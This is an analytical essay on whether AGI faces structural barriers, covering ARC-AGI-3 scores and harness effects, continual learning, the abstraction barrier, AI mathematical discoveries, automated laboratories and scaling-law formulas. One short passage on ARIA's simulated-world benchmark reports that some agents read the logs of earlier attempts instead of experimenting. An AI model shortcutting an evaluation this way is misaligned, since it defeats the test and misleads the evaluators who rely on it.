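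They also predict that machines will fail on non-ergodic data if testers hold it back from training, keep renewing it and prevent developers from optimising for it. The reason they give is that machines cannot "cope with token sequences that are absent from their training material". As stated, this is false, because language models deal with new sentences all the time. The prediction is more interesting if it is about new kinds of problem, and the best-known test of those is a set of video games.

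### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet, released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were sets of static puzzles. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, so it wanted to measure how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar.

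According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the design, a player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers, familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs to understand only basic ideas, for example that objects persist and that things fall and bounce. To make sure the games differed, the designers checked whether one short program could solve two of them.

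Of the 135 games, the foundation published 25 as a demonstration, uses 55 hidden ones to test commercial models, and keeps the other 55 under tighter guard for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so practising on the public set should help less.

Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, so its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games does not mean that every person solved every game.

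The score depends on how many actions a system needs. If a fairly good human player finished a level in h actions and the system took a actions, its score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a cap slightly above full marks. (The "fairly good" player is roughly the median among those who finished the level.) A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Trying things at random therefore earns almost nothing, even if it eventually works.

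The first results were what Landgrebe and Smith would have expected. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50 per cent, and the best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10 and 0.40 per cent.

Early evidence suggested that these scores depended partly on the harness, the program that passes each picture to the model and each action back to the game. A team at Duke University built a harness that let the model run programs to search the record of its past moves. On a variant of one public game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent, but on another game the score stayed at 0.0. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the models could see the grid and use the controls well enough, but a harness built around known games doesn't help much with unknown ones.

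Scores then rose quickly. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent, which puzzled its developers because it had beaten much longer commercial games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old material with a summary, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on those games.

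OpenAI was testing its own product on the easier games. The foundation answered that it leaves out settings specific to one company so that comparisons are fair, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But in September it tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on the hidden games. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning and summarises long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings of how much the model reasons:

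| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model starts each move with only its notes from the previous one. More reasoning usually helps, perhaps because the model can work out again what the notes leave out. With the Provider Adapter, the model keeps its earlier reasoning from move to move, and how much it reasons hardly matters.

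Some press coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, but the two figures come from different harnesses, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, admitting that its own first report had mixed them up. The fairer comparison between models is on the Standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7. The Provider Adapter results are more relevant to the question of a structural barrier, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking. OpenAI says it also uses these settings in its ordinary products, so they aren't specific to these games.

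At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, even on games that both could solve. Astra's notes from the Standard harness show that it kept track of a game by inventing a compact shorthand for where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. It was much less efficient with money. Its best run on the 55 hidden games cost about $340 a game, while the human testers' basic pay came to about $13 for each game they tried.

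A later paper, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), treats the foundation's competition separately because entries must run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. It argues that perception, rather than planning, determines results on the benchmark. For the largest models, this is hard to reconcile with the Duke experiment, in which the same model went from failure to near-perfect play while seeing the same kind of picture.

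Landgrebe and Smith don't discuss ARC-AGI-3, although their paper came out about five weeks after Astra's results. Those results count heavily against the claim that machines can't deal with problems absent from their training. The evidence would be weaker if Astra had trained on similar games. OpenAI could have trained it on large numbers of them, and outsiders can't check whether it did. The foundation thinks that developers' training had already covered its earlier puzzles, perhaps by accident, since Google's Gemini 3 used the right code for the puzzles' colours without being told it.

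The other reservation is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly say that the games don't provide the non-ergodic data they asked for. A closer test would change the rules without warning or use opponents who adapted to the system's play.

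### Learning after release

Astra learned each game by keeping a record of it, while its parameters presumably stayed fixed, as they normally do once a model is in use. Deleting the record would erase what it had learned. A system whose parameters kept changing during use would address the worry about past data more directly, because its training data would include recent events.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue that human data are running out in important fields and can't take a system much beyond what people already know. They propose an agent that learns from one continuous stream of experience over months or years. It would act in the world and judge its success by measured results, such as a patient's resting heart rate, rather than by a person's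 opinion of its answer. Such experience doesn't run out, and it gets more useful as the agent improves.

Sutton was blunter about language models in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he argued that they learn what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, they have no real goal, so the results of an action can't show whether it was right, and they don't learn from unexpected events. His criticism surprised some supporters of scaling, who often quote his essay "The Bitter Lesson". The objection about goals applies more to pretraining than to reinforcement learning on programs that either run or crash. But his point about unexpected events still holds for a model with fixed parameters, which can notice and record an unexpected result but won't predict it any better the next day unless it reads the record.

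Sutton agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that no training set can cover everything a system will meet. He concludes that machines should keep learning, while they conclude that machines must fail. A simple rule from reinforcement learning shows what continued learning can do. Suppose a bakery predicts tomorrow's sales by correcting its last estimate after each day:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (today's sales − old estimate)

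The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the rule adjusts its estimate of the baker's daily sales. If sales rise by two loaves a day, the estimate ends up 2/α loaves too low, which is 20 loaves when α is 0.1 and four when α is 0.5. The error stays limited even though the distribution never stops changing. A higher α also makes the estimate respond more to chance variation. If sales vary by chance with a standard deviation of ten loaves, the estimate varies by about two loaves when α is 0.1 and about six when it is 0.5. If a festival brings 500 extra customers, the rule will badly underestimate that day's sales whatever α is, as would a baker who hadn't heard about the festival.

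Training a large network on new data can also make it worse at what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. For example, a tiny model of a café's prices might learn from one bill, £4 for a coffee and a bun, and settle on £2 for each. If it then trains only on a new bill, £3 for a coffee alone, the coffee rises to £3 and the bun stays at £2, because the new bill has no bun on it. The model now gets the old bill wrong by a pound. Prices of £3 for the coffee and £1 for the bun would fit both bills, and training would find them if the developer mixed the old bill back in. In a large network, one parameter may contribute to thousands of skills, and it is hard to know which old examples to keep repeating.

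Developers also have reasons to freeze a model. They test it before release, and the results may no longer apply if it changes. Users can also teach a model to behave badly if it keeps learning from them. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned partly from people on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post abuse.

In 2026 developers still relied on frequent new versions and workarounds such as saved notes. For example, Anthropic's best model on ARC-AGI-3 was Claude Opus 4.6 in the spring and Claude Opus 5 in July. Repeatedly replacing a model with one trained on newer data is a slow form of learning after release, though the company's staff decide what the next version should learn. Genewein and colleagues think that training on data from a system's own interactions, both simulated and real, may solve the shortage of good human data fairly smoothly.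 They think it is equally possible that the present approach will reach its limits by the end of the decade.

Nobody seems to have shown publicly that a leading general-purpose model can update its own parameters through months of ordinary work without losing its old skills. If every attempt failed, however much computing power and old data the developers used, that would be better evidence of a lasting limit than non-ergodicity is.

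## Whether systems trained on human concepts can form and test new ones

A system that kept learning for years would still need concepts to describe what it learned. Today's language models get their concepts from people. Physicists took centuries to work out what "force" and "energy" should mean, but a student can now learn both from a textbook. Genewein and colleagues use the term "abstraction barrier" for the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human writing can only absorb and recombine the concepts in it.

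They raise it as an obstacle between AGI and superintelligence, and suggest it might keep any single system at about the human level. Most people never start a new science, so a machine that never did could still meet the performance standard for AGI. But people form smaller concepts all the time, like the baker with the tired starter, and a machine that couldn't form any would not meet that standard.

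### The mapmaker

The hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner, one of the group, and rests on an argument about what computation is. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. The voltages in a chip vary continuously. To describe the chip as computing, someone has to group many slightly different voltages together and count them all as the same symbol, such as 1.
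2. Physics doesn't settle what the symbols stand for. The same series of voltages could be a melody, the melody played backwards, or a stream of share prices.
3. Computation therefore depends on a "mapmaker", who already has concepts and assigns symbols to them.
4. The mapmaker gets concepts from experience. Someone forms the concept "red", for example, by picking out what many experiences of red things have in common.
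5. Experience comes before concepts, and concepts come before computation, so no computation can produce experience.

The second step is right about labels. Suppose the output of an electronic gate is high only when both of its inputs are high. If "high" means 1, the gate computes AND. If "high" means 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same gate computes OR. But the choice of labels doesn't change the gate's behaviour. If its output opens a door, the door opens in the same cases under either reading.

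Lerchner's conclusion is about consciousness, and he concedes most of what matters for AGI. He grants that AI simulates the recombination of concepts "flawlessly", and that a robot with sensors can connect its symbols with things in the world. He expects AGI to be a powerful tool that feels nothing. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend and extend his argument in *From Maps to Metabolism*, and also treat it as an argument about consciousness.

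Genewein and colleagues report a stronger claim by Lerchner, that computation can't "discover" new basic concepts without an experiencing agent. This claim depends on how he defines a concept. He considers an algorithm that sorts data into clusters of similar items and finds the centre of each. In his view, a cluster of red things is only a location in a mathematical space unless somebody has experienced red, so the algorithm hasn't found a concept. The critic Alex Bogdan, quoted in *Computation Enables Action*, objects that this "risks deciding the issue by definition".

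Suppose a program sorts stars by colour and brightness and finds a group of faint, hot ones that astronomers had overlooked. If membership of the group predicts how a star will age, the discovery is useful whether or not the program has had any experiences. Physicists have a concept of electron spin without having experienced it. Lerchner could reply that they built it from concepts that do come from experience. If so, new scientific concepts can come from recombining existing ones, which he says machines do well.

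He also argues that simulating a process is different from carrying it out, since a chip that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) answers such arguments by noting that a simulated calculator is a real calculator. Consciousness could be like photosynthesis or like calculation. Much of discovery is clearly like calculation, because a program that simulates a mathematician writing a valid proof has written a valid proof. A program that simulates a chemist can propose a compound but needs a laboratory to make it.

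### Text that stops at a date

To argue that this barrier exists, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern network trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the network could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

A system trained only on texts written by 1600 would probably not arrive at general relativity, but neither would a scholar locked in a library of that time. Many people worked for about three centuries to get there, and they had telescopes, pendulums and electrical equipment. This thought experiment compares a system that can only read with a civilisation that could also experiment, so it doesn't show that the system lacks something each of those people had.

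*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. The researchers measured its surprise at short descriptions of historical events, meaning how low a probability it gave to the words. According to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This measures how far the world moved away from what the old texts would lead one to expect, but it gives little evidence about whether the model could have worked out any of the new ideas itself.

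A second project tests that more directly. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a model trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text and then on further physics texts. Finally, reinforcement learning trained it to reason about why the physics of the time couldn't explain certain experimental results, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. This version scored 0.58 on its developer's physics test, and a later version did better.

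The set-up gives the model a lot of help. The developer chose the observations, knowing which ones turned out to matter, and presented them as contradictions. If the grading draws on modern physics, the rewards will also pass some of it on to the model. No historically restricted model seems to have rediscovered relativity or quantum theory unaided.

These failures are hard to interpret because the models are small. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, according to Willison's *Introducing talkie* (2026). Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, nearly 60 times as many as talkie and almost 700 times as many as the pre-1900 model. Developers can't close this gap with old books, because too few survive, and imitations written by a modern model would introduce modern concepts. A fair test would also have to let the system request any experiment possible at the time and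 tell it the result.

Invented worlds avoid both problems, since no training text describes them and researchers can test the largest models. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) proposes giving models an unfamiliar physics and examining four stages separately: inducing a law, formulating it, using it to predict, and reviewing the result. Researchers can't tell from a single score for correct answers which stage went wrong.

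ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, lets agents experiment in simulated worlds to discover hidden rules. In early runs, some agents read the logs of previous attempts, when these were visible, instead of experimenting. On one of its two benchmarks, ARIA runs each model three times in each world and reports the best attempt. That makes unreliable models look better, because they need to succeed only once. Even a perfect score would show only that the agents can find rules. A test for new concepts would need rules involving some quantity with no counterpart in ordinary physics.

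### Patching a theory or replacing it

Tom Zahavy, also at Google DeepMind, thinks present models have no mechanism for abduction, the invention of explanations. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) distinguishes abduction from induction, which generalises from examples, and deduction, which works out what follows from assumptions. He thinks AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction. His main example of abduction is general relativity, which Einstein reached with very few relevant observations. Zahavy concludes that discovery requires more than finding the shortest description of the data.

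The orbit of Mercury shows what he means. The long axis of its ellipse turns by about 43 seconds of arc a century more than Newton's theory predicts, where a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance to the power 2 + δ instead of exactly 2. For a nearly circular orbit, this turns the ellipse by about 180 × δ degrees on every trip round the sun. Mercury makes about 415 trips a century, and 180 degrees is 648,000 seconds of arc, so with δ = 0.00000016 the total is

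648,000 × 0.00000016 × 415 ≈ 43

A program looking for the shortest formula that fits Mercury's orbit would choose Hall's, which changes only the exponent in Newton's law of gravity, over a theory in which matter curves space and time. Einstein started instead from the fact that a falling person doesn't feel her own weight. Astronomers found that Hall's exponent didn't fit the Moon's motion.

This is a good objection to programs that only compress data. But Einstein had another reason to look for a new theory: in Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which special relativity doesn't allow. A machine could find such a conflict by searching accepted theories, without any new data. We need experiments to find out whether today's models can turn such a conflict into a good new theory, and Zahavy's distinction doesn't show that they never will.

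It is also hard to tell when a scientist has formed a new concept rather than adjusted an old one. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light, but found no sign of it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it get shorter, while Einstein offered a new theory in its place.

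Lorentz and Einstein used the same factor for the shortening of a moving object, √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. Their theories made the same prediction for Michelson and Morley's experiment, yet most people would say that Lorentz patched the old concepts and Einstein formed new ones. The difference showed in later physics, where Einstein's way of thinking about time led to general relativity and Lorentz's ether led to no further advances.

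### Concepts that nobody supplied

Programs have found physical laws in data. BBC Science Focus' *Would a modern computer be able to derive the equation E=mc2?* reports that in 2009 a system at Cornell University learned laws such as the conservation of momentum from a swinging pendulum. Max Tegmark and Silviu-Marian Udrescu later generated data from 100 equations in a famous physics textbook, and their system recovered all of them, according to Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything?*. But in both cases people had already chosen the quantities to measure, and the programs only had to find how those quantities were related.

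In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data* (2022), Boyuan Chen and colleagues at Columbia University gave a program only video and had it work out how few numbers it needed to predict the next frames. For a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, the program's estimate was about 4.7. Physicists use four: an angle and a speed of rotation for each arm. Two of the program's variables roughly matched the angles, but the researchers couldn't tell what the others meant.

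Chess grandmasters have learned concepts that a machine formed. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) searched its internal activity for patterns that affected its choice of moves. They discarded patterns that also appeared in human games and those that a second network couldn't learn. Then they gave four grandmasters, who are among the best players in the world, puzzles based on the remaining patterns, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. All four improved, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

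If these count as concepts, the broad claim that computation can't discover any without an experiencing agent is false. If they don't count because only a conscious being can have concepts, the claim is true by definition and doesn't limit what a machine can do. AlphaZero and the Columbia program didn't train on human writing, so they don't rule out the narrower hypothesis that a model trained on human concepts may keep falling back on them. That would be a limit of one kind of training, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that interactive learning and reinforcement learning may be needed to remove it.

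### The mathematics of 2026

Language models have made their most impressive discoveries in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list several from 2026. In one, OpenAI used a model to construct a proof that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", or break down after a finite time, when an outside force pushes the fluid. (Solutions of the much simpler equation dy/dt = y² can also blow up. If y starts at 1, the solution is y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.) The list also includes a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, and candidate refutations of a widely held assumption about how long satisfiability problems must take to solve.

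On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The company warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians have had little time to check the results that lack Lean proofs.

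A Lean proof is very strong evidence that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard theorem into an easy one without anyone noticing.

Even if most of these results hold up, they would answer questions that people asked, in terms that people defined. This is clearest for AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and an automatic test picks the best ones. It found a way to multiply certain 4-by-4 tables of numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method since 1969 needed 49. That is new and useful knowledge, but people had already set the problem and decided what would count as a better answer.

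A proof can also introduce new concepts. In Lean, every definition unfolds into the same few basic rules, so in one sense all mathematical concepts, including those that people invented, are combinations of old ones. Évariste Galois introduced groups around 1830 to explain why no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. A modern textbook defines a group in a few lines as a set with an operation that follows some rules. Mathematicians still regard the group as a great new concept because it has made many later problems easier.

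This suggests the same rough test for people and machines. If a definition takes 100 lines to set up and saves ten lines in every proof that uses it, it produces a net saving after ten proofs. One could check whether mathematicians, or other models, go on to use definitions from the 722 manuscripts elsewhere. It will take years to find out, as it did with groups, which most mathematicians ignored until long after Galois's death.

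Open problems chosen outside the company are a useful check on its own selection. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that no person had solved. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved two. This low success rate suggests that a long list of successes can come from a very large number of attempts, most of which failed.

Credit is harder to assign outside mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. The New York Times reported that a research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, at least some of the concepts Claude worked with came from people who had already recognised there was something to find.

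### Waiting for the eclipse

Testing a theory about the physical world can take decades because it requires observations, whereas checking a proof can take seconds. Einstein predicted in 1911 that the sun's gravity would bend starlight, which astronomers could then observe only during a total eclipse. War stopped a German expedition from making the measurement in 1914. By the time British astronomers made it in 1919, Einstein had doubled the amount of bending he predicted. He predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015.

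An AI system may produce hypotheses at digital speed, but anyone testing them can go only as fast as chemical reactions, heavy machinery and living things allow. Genewein and colleagues call this the embodied bottleneck and conclude that it might limit the growth of machine intelligence to the speed of experimental science.

Suppose a biology project takes eight months of thinking and four months of growing cells. An AI system that thinks a hundred times faster would cut the thinking to about two and a half days, but the project would still take a little over four months. That is nearly three times as fast, and even infinitely fast thinking couldn't make it more than three times as fast.

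Better planning can reduce the waiting too. If a chemist has 1,000 candidate catalysts and each test takes two weeks, testing them one at a time would take 38 years. With equipment for 100 tests at once, it would take 20 weeks. If a system could also rule out 900 candidates by calculation, it would take two weeks. But these methods can't shorten an individual test. A study of whether a treatment prevents cancer for ten years takes ten years, however many patients it has.

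So the bottleneck limits how fast a machine can confirm new ideas about the physical world, but not which ideas it can eventually confirm. People face the same limit, since they had to wait for the eclipse too. The bottleneck would become a barrier only if machines couldn't carry out or understand the experiments at all.

Ding and Wang think the abstraction barrier and the embodied bottleneck have the same cause, a shortage of signals from the real world that can be checked independently. A model can invent any number of categories, but it needs evidence to tell which correspond to real divisions in nature. They predict that agents learning from real trade, where a payment clears or a delivery arrives, will discover concepts beyond existing human ones faster than agents in simulations. Ding and Wang work for Alibaba, which runs some of the largest online marketplaces, so they have an interest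 in this prediction. A delivery can show that a part fitted, but it is unlikely to lead to a new law of physics.

### Robots and automated laboratories

To run experiments without people, a machine must be able to handle equipment as well as form hypotheses. LeCun often compares robots with house cats, which he says deal with the physical world better than any robot does. Cats don't form scientific theories, so a machine may not need a cat's agility to do science. The comparison is more relevant to how much practice machines need. If a robot needs a million attempts to learn a movement and each takes a minute, practice will take nearly two years. A hundred robots sharing what they learn could do it in a week. Using that many robots is expensive, but better learning methods can reduce the amount of practice needed.

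General-purpose robots are still unreliable. LeCun's JEPA designs still fail at many tasks, especially long ones. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition on fifty household chores in simulation, the winning entry earned 26 per cent of the marks, including partial credit for unfinished chores. An experiment may involve twenty or so movements, and a robot that gets each one right 80 per cent of the time and can't correct its mistakes will complete about one experiment in 87.

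Automated laboratories avoid much of this difficulty by using special equipment and always putting things in the same place. The best-known example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. It takes a compound that calculations predict is stable, proposes a recipe based on published ones, mixes and heats the powders with robotic arms, and examines the result with X-rays. If the attempt fails, it changes the recipe and tries again. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days with almost no human help.

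Other chemists then re-examined the X-ray data. Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They argued that in about two-thirds of the reported successes, it had probably made a known compound whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted, and the software had mistaken that compound for the target. The robots had worked quickly, but the laboratory was weak at determining whether a product was new. The chemists caught the mistake largely with data the laboratory had already collected.

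## The general case for scaling

Defenders of scaling would expect a later version of the A-Lab to interpret its X-ray data better, and they would say much the same about most of the sceptics' examples. Their general case has four parts. Models improve in a regular way as developers add data and computing power. Past predictions that AI would get stuck have often been wrong. Researchers can add whatever is missing. And if a system does the work, it doesn't matter whether its intelligence is genuine.

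### A formula for loss

The regularity is clearest for loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces. Developers measure it by giving a model text it hasn't seen and averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each correct next token. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of ½ would have a loss of −ln ½, or about 0.69.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes at DeepMind and fitted this formula to their losses:

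L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure what a writer will put next. The second term comes from the limited size of the network, and the third from the limited amount of training.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the dots in a published chart. The original constants didn't fit them well, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. With their corrected constants, the formula gives this loss for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens:

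1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

The same constants predict what would happen to larger models. The last column turns the loss back into a probability, e^(−L), which is a kind of average (the geometric mean) over all the tokens:

| Model | Predicted loss | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.974 | 13.9% |
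| Infinitely large network, same data | 1.892 | 15.1% |
| Ten times the parameters and ten times the data | 1.886 | 15.2% |
| Perfect predictor | 1.817 | 16.2% |

Training the model in the third row would take about a hundred times as much computing power as training Chinchilla did. The model would do slightly better than an infinitely large network trained on Chinchilla's data, so according to the formula, enlarging the network alone soon stops helping.

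DeepMind tested the analysis by training Chinchilla, which took about the same computing power as its earlier model Gopher but had a quarter as many parameters and much more training data. As the analysis implied, the smaller model performed better. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0.

The formula is less reliable far from the models it was fitted to. The original estimate of E was 1.69 and the corrected one is 1.82. On the corrected figures, that difference is about four-fifths of the gap between Chinchilla and a perfect predictor, so these experiments leave it unclear how much room for improvement remains. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that a formula of this form described the original data well but made worse predictions as the jump in computing power grew. An older scaling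 law has no E. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* points out that the two laws behave similarly within a certain range and very differently beyond it.

### From loss to abilities

Even with a perfect forecast of loss, we wouldn't know whether a model could do a company's accounts. Chinchilla predicted every kind of text in a large collection better than Gopher did, but it scored lower than Gopher on four of 57 exam subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

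Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them. On others, performance fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no trend. Lourie and colleagues think better measurement methods may remove some of these irregularities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds well to ability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, but developers change their data from one model to the next, and reinforcement learning doesn't minimize this kind of loss.

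Average scores can also hide a barrier. If a test covers a hundred abilities, and models steadily master 99 of them but make no progress on the last, the average will rise smoothly to 99 per cent. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a milder version of this in real models, whose average performance follows a smooth curve while performance on individual tasks improves, levels off or gets worse.

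Sceptics can make the same mistake in the other direction. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) treats a score of 90 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, as a stand-in for AGI. He calculates that scores will level off near 95 per cent however much computing power developers add. But he fitted an S-shaped curve, which levels off by design, to a test on which nobody can score more than 100 per cent. He also used 0.34, the exponent for parameters, as the exponent for computing power. If developers split the extra computing power between parameters and data as the formula recommends, the right exponent is αβ/(α + β), or about 0.15 with the original constants.

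### The Bitter Lesson and some old predictions

The historical part of the case usually starts with Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, which makes building in what they know one of the few ways to improve a system. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and before long a general method overtakes the one that relies on built-in knowledge. Sutton concludes that researchers shouldn't build in their own ideas about space or objects, only methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

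Sutton's argument supports general methods rather than language models in particular, and he has since criticised language models for learning what people would say. Genewein and colleagues also note that pure search soon runs out of computing power, so practical systems need some built-in assumptions. If these are too restrictive, they set a limit that more computing power can't remove. Sutton's argument is therefore compatible with structural barriers in systems whose designers built in the wrong assumptions.

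Several people who predicted such limits were wrong:

- In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. The program that beat the world champion in 1997 could do nothing but play chess.
- In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 63.4 per cent in June 2023. Chinchilla passed that figure in March 2022.
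- In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year.

Hofstadter's mistake helps sceptics as much as defenders of scaling, because it shows that a machine can succeed at a task without the general ability that people thought the task required. LeCun's mistake is more damaging to the sceptics' case, because he gave a reason why a whole class of systems must fail at something, and a system of that class soon did it.

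A more recent prediction has had mixed results. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argued that current models couldn't solve "insight problems" unless someone had already published the answer. One of his examples is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chequered board after two opposite corners are cut off. Trying every arrangement would take a person too long, but the answer is obvious once she notices that each domino covers one black and one red square. The missing corners were the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and the dominoes can't cover them.

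The open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 count heavily against this prediction. Roitblat could say that those problems needed patience rather than insight, but he would have to explain how to tell which of the two a problem needs before a machine solves it.

His broader claim still holds. He lists 17 things that people contribute to a language model's success, such as the training data, the choice of problems and the measures of progress, and only one that the machine contributes, adjusting its parameters. He argues that a system can't be generally intelligent until it can take a problem from first noticing it to checking the solution. AI systems now do far more of this than his list suggests, but in September 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* that "people still set our research priorities".

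Optimists have a poor record too. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that in "a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The failure of pessimists' predictions was poor evidence for this one, which went unfulfilled for decades. Past mistakes are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about AI, but they are weak evidence for or against any particular argument for a barrier.

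### Adding whatever is missing

The most flexible part of the case is that researchers can repair each weakness as they find it. Genewein and colleagues match each of their seven possible bottlenecks with ways to overcome it:

| Possible bottleneck | What might overcome it |
|---|---|
| Good training data run out | Simulations, data from the system's own attempts, methods that need less data |
| Money, chips and energy can't keep up | Income from AI, greater efficiency, more infrastructure |
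| Large neural networks can't reach AGI | Additions to the present approach or a new one, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder | AI systems that do research |
| Systems can't form new concepts | Large groups of systems, learning through interaction |
| Nobody can test superhuman abilities properly | Automated tests, AI help for human judges |
| Governments or the public slow development | Economic pressure, rivalry between countries |

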